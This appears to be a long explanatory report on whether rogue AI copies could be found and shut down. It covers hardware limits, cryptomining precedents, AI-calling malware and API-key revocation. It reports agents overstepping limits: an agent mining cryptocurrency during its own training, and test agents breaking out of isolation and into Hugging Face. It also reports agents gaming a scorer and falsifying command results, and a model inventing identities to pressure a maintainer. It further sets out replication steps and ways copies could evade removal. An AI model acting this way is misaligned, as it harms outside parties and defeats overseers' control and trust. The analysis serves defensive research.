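Success rose with the ECI score within each company's series, but models with nearly equal scores had very different success rates. GPT-5 never produced a working copy in 47 runs, while Opus 4.5 did so in about one run in six. GPT-5.4 had a slightly higher score than Opus 4.6 and succeeded less than half as often. A small model that equals GLM-5.2 on the ECI could therefore still fail at copying. A small model with a lower score could also succeed, since Qwen3.6-27B had already copied itself in a third of its runs against Palisade's first target, on a data-centre accelerator.

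It is unclear whether any model with 30 billion parameters or fewer had matched GLM-5.2 by early December 2026, and no public report describes one completing Anthropic's copying sequence alone. The most interesting candidate is a family of 27-billion-parameter models. On 24 November, PrismML released Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B, a version of Qwen3.8 27B compressed to 5.9 gigabytes, according to HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bを5.9GBまで省メモリ化しつつエージェント性能を維持したAIモデル「Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B」が公開される*. PrismML's benchmarks compare it with the original Qwen model and an earlier Bonsai, not with GLM-5.2.

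Each weight in a ternary model can take only three values. PrismML's ternary model uses about 1.75 bits per parameter, making it less than half the size of the 4-bit version in the earlier memory table, and it would fit on an ordinary 8-gigabyte gaming card. That would leave only about 2 gigabytes for working memory, enough for 8,000 tokens in an older design and several times that in newer ones. PrismML showed the model finding a software bug, writing a fix and testing it, using 180 tool calls and no internet connection. That is a long task for such a small file, but the company ran the demonstration itself, and repairing a program is different from breaking into someone else's computer.

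### Why cheap devices may take longer

Compression reduces the memory a model needs more than the time it takes to run. Ternary Bonsai could fit on three of Anthropic's television boxes instead of fifteen. But it uses all 27 billion parameters for every token, while the Gemma model Anthropic tested uses 4 billion. The boxes would have to read about three times as much data from memory per token. If speed fell in proportion and the model needed as many tokens as Gemma, setting up a copy would take 9 to 19 days. If its boxes were cleaned up at the same rate as Mirai infections whose owners received no warning, a three-box copy would last only about three and a half days.

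Newer models also tend to write more. Reasoning models gain ability partly by working through a problem at length before they answer, which takes more computation per use. A commenter on the LessWrong post about catch-up progress notes that this separates the compute needed to run a model from the compute needed to train it. Willison cites Artificial Analysis's finding that GLM-5.2 used 43,000 output tokens per task, more than other leading open models. A task of that length would take 31 hours at 0.39 tokens per second, the speed of Anthropic's television boxes, and 18 minutes on a gaming card producing 39 tokens per second.

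The trend may be getting worse for slow hardware. GLM-5.4, two flagships later, used about 15 times as many tokens as Google's Gemini 4 Neon in an early independent test, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. Its loop transformer design passes text through the same layers repeatedly, which gets more capability from each stored weight but takes more computation. Its developer, Z.ai, said it performs like a model of 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but had not published benchmark results to support this.

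Z.ai has also held back GLM-5.4's weights until it finishes strengthening the model's safeguards, and has given no date. If other developers do the same, the open-weight lag will grow. But Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash with open weights on the first day. Delaying only the largest models would do less to slow rogue copies on household hardware, which could not run those models anyway.

Memory is scarce and expensive. China AI Dispatch's *the daily driver* reports that Micron's chief executive expects the shortage to last beyond 2027, and that Apple and Android manufacturers have raised prices. Cheap devices were gaining memory slowly even before the shortage. Television boxes commonly had 1 or 2 gigabytes in 2016, and the ones Anthropic bought ten years later had between 1 and 4. The memory on Nvidia's best gaming card rose from 24 gigabytes in 2020 to 32 in 2025. Almost all the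 fall in the hardware requirement has therefore come from better models rather than better household devices. The shortage could speed up the improvement in models, because developers who want customers to run models at home have more reason to make them small.

### Absolute and relative ability

Everything above concerns a fixed level of ability. If a certain level is enough to cause harm, hardware can only delay the harm, because a model that reaches that level will eventually fit on a gaming card and then on something cheaper. On this reading, hardware stops being a limit within a year or two of the ability first appearing in a data centre.

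But defenders improve too. If they use the newest models to find and fix flaws, an intruder needs more ability each year to break into the same server. A model that fits on a gaming graphics card would still be 6 to 12 months behind the newest models, and defenders could run many more copies of a better one. Hardware requirements would then continue to limit intruders as frontier models improve.

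The stability of the open-weight lag supports the relative reading. Open models improved enormously between 2023 and 2026, but they did not reduce the number of months by which they trail the frontier. Their gap in ability may even be growing, because faster progress at the leading companies would widen it even if the lag in months stayed the same. METR estimates that models at Anthropic have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The acceleration is much clearer when METR includes models that Anthropic has kept internal.

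Defenders sometimes get the strongest tools first. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI has limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers and that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing. Firefox normally updates itself, so fixes can reach most users quickly.

The response to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how defenders can lose this advantage. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that closed models failed the company during its defense, and it turned to GLM-5.2. The newsletter's team had a similar experience when Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged its request for a security scan of some software. Defenders whose closed models fail them in this way have only their hardware advantage left.

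An experiment could distinguish between the two readings. Researchers could test each new AI model that runs on a gaming card against two groups of targets, one left as it was in 2026 and one that defenders kept repairing with the best tools available. If success rates rose against both groups, that would favour the absolute reading. If they rose against the neglected machines but stayed flat against the maintained ones, the relative reading would be right about maintained machines. The replication experiments so far used targets with no active defence, so they measured only absolute ability.

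The answer probably depends on the machine. A fixed level of ability will keep working on unpatched television boxes, but owners are more likely to maintain data-centre accelerators. Copies might then survive on neglected devices while losing access to the hardware they would need to run fast or become numerous.

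## Observation: hijacked accelerators and hiding in legitimate cloud workloads

Thieves have used other people's servers for years, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. A mining program guesses numbers until one passes a test set by the currency's network, which then pays a reward, so it can turn almost any stolen computing power into money. Miners have often stayed on hijacked servers for months, even though a data-centre accelerator ought to be a bad place for an intruder to settle, since its owner pays for it and usually maintains it. No rogue AI copy is publicly known to have done this, but the owners and cloud companies that had to remove the miners would also have to remove rogue copies.

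### Mining on other people's machines

In November 2021 Google reported on 50 recently hijacked machines in its cloud. Intruders had used 86 per cent of them to mine cryptocurrency. In most of those cases the mining software arrived within 22 seconds of the break-in, so a script must have installed it. Air and colleagues' agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to break into a machine and set up a copy.

Owners often learn about mining from the bill. Microsoft reported in 2023 that some victims had run up more than $300,000 in charges, and advised customers to watch for unexpected increases in their quota, the limit on how much computing an account can use. In a campaign that Amazon Web Services described in December 2025, miners were running within ten minutes of the thieves' first login with stolen credentials. The thieves also turned on a setting meant to prevent accidental deletion, so owners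 had to turn it off before they could delete the machines. This small obstacle could defeat an automatic clean-up that didn't allow for it.

A bill doesn't expose stolen computing if it goes to the thief. According to US prosecutors, Charles Parks of Nebraska obtained $3.5 million worth of computing from two cloud companies between January and August 2021 without paying, and used it to mine about $970,000 in cryptocurrency. He opened accounts under invented company names, persuaded the providers to raise his limits and postpone payment, and deflected their questions about his usage. At the H100 price used earlier, $3.5 million would rent 135 accelerators for a year. The providers could see that something was odd, but Parks delayed them for months with plausible explanations, which an AI agent can also write.

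### The ShadowRay campaigns

Two mining campaigns specifically targeted AI hardware. They exploited Ray, a free program that spreads AI work across a group of computers (a cluster). Ray's developers intend it for closed networks, so it accepts jobs from anyone who can reach it, but many users leave it open to the internet. Security databases list this unrestricted access as a critical flaw, but the developers consider it a design choice, so no update simply fixes it.

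The Hacker News (2025) dates the first campaign to between September 2023 and March 2024. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe the second in *ShadowRay 2.0*. Their employer, Oligo Security, discovered it in early November 2025 after noticing that some of its customers used Ray, though none of those customers was a victim. Oligo found evidence that the campaign could have started in September 2024, in which case it ran for about 14 months before anyone reported it.

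The number of Ray servers open to the internet grew from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign to more than 230,000. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed that only a portion of these were vulnerable or already compromised, and some were decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers. They don't estimate how many had accelerators, the number that would matter most to a rogue copy.

The attackers disguised their programs and left some of each machine's capacity free so owners would be less likely to notice a slowdown. They were much less careful about their records. Ray's job history on the hijacked clusters listed their commands, and they kept their mining scripts in a public repository on GitLab, a site for sharing code, where the researchers could follow the edits from day to day.

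GitLab removed the repository on 5 November after a report from Oligo. By 10 November the attackers had a new one on GitHub, and when that disappeared on 17 November, they replaced it the same day. Closing the repository interrupted the campaign for five days at most, even though hijacked machines checked it for new instructions every 15 minutes. To end the campaign, the owners of the hijacked machines would have had to clean their clusters and take them off the open internet.

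Lumelsky and Elbaz believe the attackers were mining on Nvidia A100s. On one machine, 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory were in use while Ray's control panel showed no GPU activity, which they interpret as a hidden miner. They may be right, but an owner's idle AI model would look much the same. The attackers were also mining Monero, a currency designed to favour ordinary processors. There is therefore stronger evidence that the attackers controlled machines with accelerators than that they used the accelerators. Control matters more for a rogue copy, and 24 gigabytes would be enough for the 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter.

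Several criminal groups were competing for the same clusters. They shut down each other's miners, blocked each other's connections and often stopped the owners' legitimate work. A rogue copy running on one of these machines could lose it to one of these groups before the owner noticed either intruder.

### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company knows who opened an account, what it has rented and how much it owes. It can also measure the power its servers draw, how busy they are, and how much data they exchange with which addresses. These signals reveal less about a rogue copy than about a miner:

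| Signal | Miner | Rogue copy |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | Rises sharply if the thief starts new machines | The same, but may not change if the copy uses machines the customer already rents |
| Account | Stolen, or opened under a false name | The same |
| Processor load | Usually high and steady | Rises and falls, as with other AI services |
| Network traffic | Regular contact with a mining service | A large download, then contact with many possible addresses |
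| Contents of memory | A known mining program | Often a model that other customers also run |

The first signal depends heavily on the customer's size. Two H100s cost about $4,300 a month. A small business that normally spends $300 would notice the increase, but for a company that spends a million dollars a month it would be 0.4 per cent.

Cloud companies can sometimes look at the content of their customers' computations, but they usually don't, because customers pay them to keep it private. Since 2022 Google has offered a service that scans the memory of customers' virtual machines from outside for cryptocurrency-mining software. A similar scan could perhaps find a stolen closed model if the developer gave the cloud company something to search for. It would be of little use against a rogue copy of an open-weight model, since finding Qwen on a rented accelerator is not evidence of a crime.

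*Confidential computing* prevents even this kind of scan. The chip encrypts the customer's data in memory with a key that never leaves the hardware, so the cloud company's staff and management software cannot read it. Google says its memory scanner does not work on confidential machines. When the machine starts, the chip also measures the software it loads and signs a statement of the result, called an *attestation*, which the customer can check before sending any private data. Nvidia's H100 was the first widely sold accelerator with confidential computing.

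Confidential computing slows language models only slightly. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested it on an H100 in 2024 and found that most requests slowed by less than 7 per cent, though some of the researchers worked for a company that sells confidential computing. A rogue copy that rented such a machine would get the same privacy as any other customer, which would make it harder to find. But the cloud company would still see the bill, the power use and the volume of traffic, and could switch the machine off just as easily.

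### Telling one workload from another

Researchers have identified programs from the electricity they use, without reading any of their data. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), Bogdan Copos and Sean Peisert measured the power consumption of a rack of scientific computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Programs differ in how they use the processor and memory, and these differences show up in the power consumption. Their method reached up to 95 per cent precision (the share of its identifications that were right) and 95 per cent recall (the share of a program's runs that it identified).

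Mining is even easier to recognise because it repeats the same calculation over and over. In *Mining on Someone Else's Dime*, Rashid Tahir and colleagues (2017) detected it using hardware counters that record events such as memory accesses. They reported a detection rate of about 99.7 per cent for miners on both ordinary processors and graphics cards, with almost no loss of speed.

Results like these are hard to apply to a search for rogue copies, partly because rogue copies would be rare. Suppose a cloud company has a million workloads, 100 of which are rogue copies. A detector that caught 95 per cent of the copies and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everything else would produce 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, and the company would have to question thousands of paying customers to find the real ones.

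The more basic difficulty is that these methods identify the type of program, not who controls it. A rogue copy of Qwen and a company's customer-service assistant built on Qwen both process the whole prompt first, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then write the answer one token at a time, which mostly involves reading weights from memory. They probably use the same inference software. Legitimate agents also run all night, send commands to other computers and download large files. Even a perfect detector of language-model inference would flag the cloud company's legitimate AI customers along with any rogue copy.

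Context helps more. Inference is suspicious on an account that has never used AI, or on a cluster whose owner thinks it is idle. A copy that tries to spread also has to do things that most AI services don't, such as scanning networks and trying stolen passwords, both of which security teams already look for.

### How good a guide are the miners?

The mining campaigns suggest that many owners would fail to notice a rogue copy. Some owners left clusters with expensive accelerators open to the internet for months, and an outside company made the discovery. A copy could in some ways be harder to notice than a miner. Miners earn money only while running and have to keep reporting to a mining service, but a copy whose only goal was to survive could stay idle for most of the day without contacting any particular service.

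But these durations are for whole campaigns, which can last for months even if owners clean each machine within days. The closest figure for a single machine in the second ShadowRay campaign is a remote connection that stayed open for 22 hours, which doesn't show how long the machine stayed infected. If a copy typically lasted 22 hours, and each replication took 54 minutes, as in Air and colleagues' four-machine chain, one copy could make about 24 others. That assumes enough vulnerable machines with free accelerators and no time spent looking for them. A real copy would have to find at least one such machine within the 22 hours, and nobody knows how long that would take.

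Mining software can also run in places where a large model cannot. It can use a fraction of almost any machine, and each guess is independent of the others, so a thief who loses half the machines still earns half the income. A model, however, needs enough memory to hold all of it at once. If an owner's job takes up 70 of an accelerator's 80 gigabytes, a miner can still run in the background, but the 27-billion-parameter model would not fit in the remaining 10 gigabytes even at 4 bits. If the model started first, the owner's job would run out of memory and crash, and engineers investigate a crash sooner than the slight slowdown a miner causes.

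Eviction harms a copy less than this comparison suggests if the whole model fits on one machine. The copy's instructions and notes are a small amount of text it can store elsewhere, and loading a 119-gigabyte file from a fast disk takes a minute or two. Like a miner, it doesn't need to coordinate with other copies. A copy split across several machines, by contrast, stops whenever it loses one of them. Mining is therefore a fairly good guide to how long a small model could remain on neglected accelerators, but a poor guide for a model that needs eight chips at once.

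### An agent that mined cryptocurrency during its own training

In one case, described in *Let It Flow* (Weixun Wang and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent did the mining. A team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba was training ROME, a 30-billion-parameter agent, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. Some looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and others like mining traffic.

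The developers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals during different training runs. They compared the times of the firewall's alerts with their training records and found that the traffic occurred while the agent was running code. The agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the team's GPUs for mining, though its tasks required neither. The developers attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning, which can lead an agent to try actions that nobody intended.

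The firewall detected the agent's network traffic, not its use of the GPUs, even though the GPUs belonged to the team and the mining took computing power away from their own training run. The developers don't say how long the mining lasted or how much it earned, and no outside group has confirmed their account. The agent didn't copy itself anywhere, so its model was still on the team's servers, where they could stop it once they knew what was happening.

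### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is better documented, because both OpenAI and outside investigators published long reports. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored and then trick the scorer.

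OpenAI says the models ran in its internal evaluation environment throughout the attack. Only their commands reached Hugging Face. The agents ran code on 41 of the site's dataset workers, the server processes that handle uploaded data, where a small script collected new commands every five seconds and returned the results. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single worker to administrator-level control across several clusters. The arrangement resembled a hosted-model replicator because the model ran in one company's data centre and affected systems in another's.

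Hugging Face could therefore expel the agents but could not switch them off. OpenAI (2026) credited the company with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems, and Wijk and colleagues date the loss of access to 13 July. By then many of the agents' runs had already ended, on 12 July, for reasons that the investigators could not establish. OpenAI took longer to act, as its own timeline shows:

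| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the software store | A team noticed some of the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Staff on duty let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic crashed the software store | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it had found |
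| 7–8 July | Testing resumed, and agents were soon online again | No response recorded for these dates |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not yet know |
| 19–20 July | A tool detected unusual activity by accounts linked to the store | Stopped the test |
| 23–25 July | | Locked down the model's weights, then ended all training and inference with it |

The test ended 23 days after the scanning alert on 27 June, a delay that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasises. OpenAI owned the accelerators, the network and the model throughout. Owning the hardware gave it complete power to stop the agents, but no alert in its account came from the accelerators. The agents were supposed to be using them, so only their network behaviour was unusual.

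The clean-up shows how hard it can be to keep agents from returning, even inside one company. OpenAI closed the first route to the internet on 5 and 6 July, but the agents found another within days. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to become administrators again. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts and six running programs that agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. None of this depended on a copy of the model surviving, because a different model could use the remaining access just as well.

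OpenAI also had trouble accounting for its own copies. By 23 July its staff had reported that everything using the model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another saved version that had been receiving little traffic and shut it down. OpenAI then moved the files to restricted storage and, according to Fortune (2026), described the main prototype as "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from research access. If a company can overlook a version of its model on its own servers, an inventory of stolen copies on other people's servers would be much less reliable.

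Records kept on the affected machines may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the results of some commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. All the cases were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than human investigators. A cloud company that suspects a customer's machine would still do better to rely on measurements from outside it, such as network traffic and power use, than on logs that an intruder could alter.

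Other laboratories and outside researchers have reported incidents since. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malware. Anthropic found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was dealing with real people. Instructions may therefore fail where switching off the hardware would work. The research group Transluce reported on 28 September that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June. The attempts apparently failed, but the report came four months after the first one, and Transluce could not say with confidence whose agents they were. If defenders don't know who owns the hardware, they can't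 ask the owner to switch off the agent.

### Have any weights escaped?

As of early December 2026, there was no public report of an AI agent copying its own weights out of its owner's control and continuing to run elsewhere. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion lists stolen credentials, private code and test data, but no model weights. This is only weak evidence that the agents could not have taken the weights, because they were trying to get a better score. OpenAI promises tighter control of access to model weights in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so it evidently considers them worth protecting further.

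People have leaked model weights more than once. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the files on a public forum. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but copies continued to circulate. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a quantised version of a model the company had shared privately, as Mistral's chief executive confirmed. Neither company recovered its model. These cases confirm that stored weights are almost impossible to recall. They don't show whether defenders could shut down copies that were trying to keep running, because the people who ran the leaked files did so on their own computers and could stop whenever they liked.

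## Observation: agents and malware that use someone else's model

A hosted-model replicator uses a model that somebody else runs instead of copying the weights. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of an agent spreading out of control in this way. But criminals and government hackers already use malware that depends on a hosted model, and providers have begun to cut off its access.

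### What a copy needs

*Personality self replicators*, the Alignment Forum post about OpenClaw agents, gives a harmless example. A user tells her agent to copy itself and goes to bed. The agent then:

1. rents an ordinary server through her account with a cloud company;
2. downloads the OpenClaw harness from its public repository;
3. sends over the text files that hold its character, instructions and memory;
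4. starts the harness, which connects to a model and carries on from those files.

The files are about 50 kilobytes, roughly a seventieth of the size of WannaCry, and the post's author thinks the free servers that some companies offer could run the copy. Memory, power and transfer times, which limit other AI copies, hardly affect this one.

Each copy does need money for the model, or somebody else's account. A commenter under the post estimated that one coin of the cryptocurrency ether would buy about 500 million tokens. A parent agent could give the whole coin to one new copy or split it among 100, with 5 million tokens each. He expected the second strategy to win, because today's agents are bad at keeping their money and a thief who emptied one wallet would stop only one copy. However, 5 million tokens may not last long, because an agent usually resends its whole text with each request.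 With 50,000 tokens of text, it could make only 100 requests, fewer than Guan and colleagues' worm typically needed for one target, although many providers charge less for repeated text.

### Who could shut it down

The post's author expects that the first difficulty would be noticing such an agent, since to a hosting company it looks like any other web application that calls a model. After that, the hosting company can switch off its server, the model's provider can refuse its requests, and payment companies can block its money. Security researchers might also find a flaw in its harness that lets them disable it. The author thinks all this could be anywhere from simple to very difficult, and would be hardest if the agent used an open-weight model and ran on a decentralised network with no company in charge. A project called Moltbunker advertised such a network, though the author suspects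 it is a cryptocurrency scam.

Several people replied that the danger was not yet serious. One had been running an OpenClaw agent for research and found that it rarely acted without asking permission. He thought a frontier model would refuse to spread itself even if told to, but expected this to change in six to nine months, when open-weight models matched Claude Opus 4.6. The author put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20 per cent because only a few companies had models good enough to run such an agent, which gave those companies "a very powerful point of intervention".

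That advantage has probably shrunk since. By June, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was probably near Opus 4.6 in general ability, judging by yaroslavvb's comparison. Any company with enough accelerators can offer an open-weight model to customers, so defenders would have to persuade many companies, rather than three or four, to refuse the agent.

People in the replies also disagreed about how easily a provider could recognise an agent's requests. If every copy's prompt contained the same unusual passage, the provider could search for it. The author answered that providers together process tens of trillions of tokens a day, and that successful agents would try to blend in. These are fair objections when investigators have no leads, but the search would be much easier if they had captured one copy. They could learn what to look for from its files, at least until other copies rewrote theirs.

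### Malware that already calls a model

A program that uses a hosted model normally sends an *API key*, a password that tells the provider which account to bill. Google and the security company SentinelOne have described several malicious programs that work this way. The table also includes QUIETVAULT, which uses AI tools it finds on the victim's computer.

| Program | Model | Access | Known use |
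|---|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | GPT-4 | Keys stored in the program | No evidence that anyone deployed it |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini | One key stored in the program | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen, 32 billion parameters, through Hugging Face | Probably stolen keys | Russian state hackers used it against Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | Tools already on the victim's computer | The victim's own | Real thefts of passwords and keys |
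| HONESTCUE | Gemini | Not reported | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Gemini | Keys that its operators can replace remotely | An Android backdoor, absent from Google's app shop in May 2026 |
| exploit_agent | Several, both hosted and local | Keys that the operator enters | Apparently aimed at French websites |

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) identifies PROMPTSTEAL as the first malware that Google saw calling a language model in a live operation. The model writes short commands that collect documents and information about the computer. PROMPTFLUX comes closest to a replicator because it tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared folders. It also uses Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software won't recognise it, but it was unfinished and couldn't yet break into anything. In most of these programs, the model does one job inside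 ordinary malware, so they are evidence about dependence on a model provider, but only weak evidence that an agent could manage its own spread.

Depending on a model provider has already proved a weakness for malware. MalTerminal called GPT-4 through an address that closed in late 2023, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant*. Any remaining copies would then have lost their model without anyone trying to stop them. PROMPTFLUX avoids this problem because it requests whichever version of Gemini is current, but Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind it.

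Investigators can also use keys to find the malware. SentinelLABS's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes how SentinelOne's research team searched a year of files on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files, for text in the formats that model providers use for keys. The team found more than 6,000 different keys in over 7,000 files. Most of the files were harmless programs whose developers had left a key in by mistake, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. The team found MalTerminal by concentrating on files with several keys. Cyber Security News' *LLM-enabled MalTerminal Malware GPT-4* suggests that the extra keys were spares.

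Newer malware is harder to disable. According to the May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), PROMPTSPY's operators can send it new Gemini keys and new addresses for one of its servers without reinstalling it. Google disabled the assets it knew about, but an operator with another key and a working connection to the infected phones could restore the service.

Refusing individual requests is less reliable than closing accounts. The HONESTCUE malware prompts Gemini for short pieces of ordinary-looking code and assembles them into something harmful on the victim's computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) says that such a prompt would be unlikely to seem malicious to anyone who didn't know where it came from.

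A model provider's records can reveal more than the malware itself. In 2025, Iranian state hackers asked Gemini for help with a script that contained their control server's address and encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group used this information to disrupt the wider campaign. A provider receives every request as text, so a rogue copy that uses a hosted model exposes its plans to the provider if the provider keeps the text and someone reads it.

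### Stolen access

Criminals who lose one account can buy another. They also steal keys from poorly protected software and resell access, a trade known as *LLMjacking*. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes underground services that pass customers' requests to models through other people's accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group also reports automated systems that register new accounts, use up their free trials and then switch to others.

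Victims can lose large sums before they notice. In some cases that Google's incident responders handled in 2026, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day, and the total in the worst case reached $1 million, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. At the price used earlier, $100,000 would rent about 1,400 H100s for a day. A copy with a stolen key can therefore use a lot of data-centre hardware without breaking into a data centre, and its owner doesn't have to find, install or hide any chips.

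The trade still depends on a small number of models. Google's investigators found that Xanthorox, which criminals advertised as a private AI running on its own servers, relied on several commercial products, including Gemini. Google closed the accounts they identified. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that criminals struggle to develop their own models. Nearly all stolen keys are for services from the same few companies, so a seller with thousands of keys has far fewer independent sources than it may appear.

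One advantage for defenders is that the rightful owner of a stolen key wants it cancelled and can usually cancel it in minutes, whereas the owner of a hijacked television box may not know how to clean it. Most of the delay comes before the key's owner discovers the theft.

### Model servers left open

A copy doesn't need keys if it finds a model that anyone can use. Ollama is a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. By default it accepts requests only from that computer, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, and it doesn't require a password.

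SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study conducted with the internet-scanning company Censys, recorded 175,108 different Ollama hosts over 293 days. An earlier survey, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, found 10,600, of which 1,500 answered a test question. NewMaxx (2026) cites an estimate of about 300,000 from the security company Cyera. These figures don't give a reliable growth rate because the surveys used different methods. The 293-day count includes every machine that was open at any point in that period, and 36 per cent of the hosts appeared only once.

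Far fewer servers are useful. About 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the sightings, and around 5,000 combined good capabilities with an average uptime of 87 per cent, so about 4,350 of these would be available at any moment. If each could serve ten copies, as each accelerator did in Guan and colleagues' experiment, together they could support about 43,000 copies. That estimate is probably too high, because many of the hosts are likely to be slower than a data-centre accelerator and their owners also use them.

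Most open servers also run small models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, on 26 per cent of hosts, and most models were in 4-bit form. Models of this size could not complete Zhou and Freeman's copying sequence alone, so a copy that lost its commercial account and fell back on an open server might keep running but lose the ability to spread. Hardware therefore still limits the copy, because models small enough to run on ordinary computers are also weaker. This limit will weaken as small models improve and owners install them.

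SentinelLABS concludes that no central authority could switch these servers off. Many are on home networks, and for 16 to 19 per cent of hosts, depending on the method, the researchers couldn't classify the network. Defenders would have to persuade thousands of owners to change a setting. This is much like cleaning up a botnet, except that the owners opened these machines themselves.

### What revoking a key achieves

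Revoking a key stops every copy that uses it at once, however many there are and however fast they are multiplying, whereas in the earlier population arithmetic, copies disappeared one at a time. A million copies with one built-in key are easier to stop than a hundred with separate accounts at different companies. No other method of removal gets easier in this way as the population grows, and ordinary worms that carry all their own instructions don't have this weakness.

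Spare keys erode the advantage quickly. Suppose that providers find and revoke 90 per cent of all the keys in use, and that a copy can continue with any one that still works. If its keys fail independently, the chance that a copy with *k* keys survives is

**1 − 0.9ᵏ**

This is 10 per cent for a copy with one key, 27 per cent with three and 41 per cent with five. Keys from one provider or one criminal seller would often fail together, so five of those would help much less than five from different sources. A copy that can also use open servers, or run a small model of its own, may always have a model to use.

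Partial revocation also changes which copies remain. If half the population had one key each and half had five, about 80 per cent of the survivors would be copies with five. One reply to *Personality self replicators* compares this to antibiotic resistance and advises against measures unlikely to eliminate every replicator in an environment. The author agreed, if the copies really were varying and competing. The advice goes too far as a rule for providers, because they would have to leave a fraudster's account open while they looked for the others. The comparison better supports having providers share what they know and revoke all the keys on the same day, which gives the copies less chance to replace lost keys. Providers also have to act promptly, which OpenAI failed to do before the Hugging Face break-in.

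The closest precedent is the *command server* of a botnet, the computer from which its operators send instructions. When police seize it, the infected machines stop receiving orders but stay infected. From 2009 a group of companies blocked most of the web addresses through which Conficker's makers could have controlled it, but millions of computers still carried the worm years later. A hosted-model copy that lost access to its model would be in a similar state. Its harness, notes and stolen passwords would remain on the machine, and a new key of a few dozen characters could restart it. A dormant copy with its own weights would need an accelerator to run again.

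Police used Emotet's seized servers to send infected computers a file that uninstalled the malware, though criminals later rebuilt Emotet. A model provider could in theory remove rogue copies the same way, because an agent's harness runs the commands that the model returns. The provider would have to be certain which requests came from rogue copies, since the same reply could damage a legitimate customer's computer.

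## Policy studies and law: who could cut off the hardware

No model provider can cut off rogue copies that carry their own weights, so defenders would need help from whoever controls the copies' chips, electricity or network connection. The argument that hardware makes rogue copies removable depends on these people having the power to cut a copy off and knowing where it is running.

### Five partial levers

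| Who | What they can cut off | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Sales and support for new accelerators | Chips already sold |
| Cloud companies | Any account or machine in their own data centres | Chips that belong to anyone else |
| Payment firms | Cards, bank transfers and some cryptocurrency | Copies that steal their computing power |
| Electricity suppliers | Power to a whole building | Single machines, and sites with generators |
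| Internet providers | A customer's connection | Anything a copy can do offline |

Cloud companies are best placed to cut off a rogue AI copy, because they can suspend one account without affecting other customers. Five companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, so a few phone calls could in principle reach those who control it. But the caller would have to know which account to suspend, and cloud companies can rarely tell a rogue copy from a lawful customer running the same model.

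Chip makers have little control over chips they have already sold. Nvidia's chief security officer wrote in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switch and shouldn't have one, because hackers could exploit it. He was responding to proposals about exports, but his objection is stronger for rogue AI, since an agent that is good at breaking into computers might use the switch against the defenders. A chip maker can refuse to sell more chips to a suspicious buyer, but this wouldn't affect an existing copy until its hardware wore out.

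Payment firms can freeze a card or a bank account, and the companies behind some dollar-linked cryptocurrencies can freeze coins at a particular address, but nobody can do this with bitcoin. Richard Ngo thought it would be relatively easy to stop rogue copies from paying for computing power. He may be right about copies that rent from large companies, but blocking payments wouldn't stop copies on hijacked machines, which don't pay for computing power.

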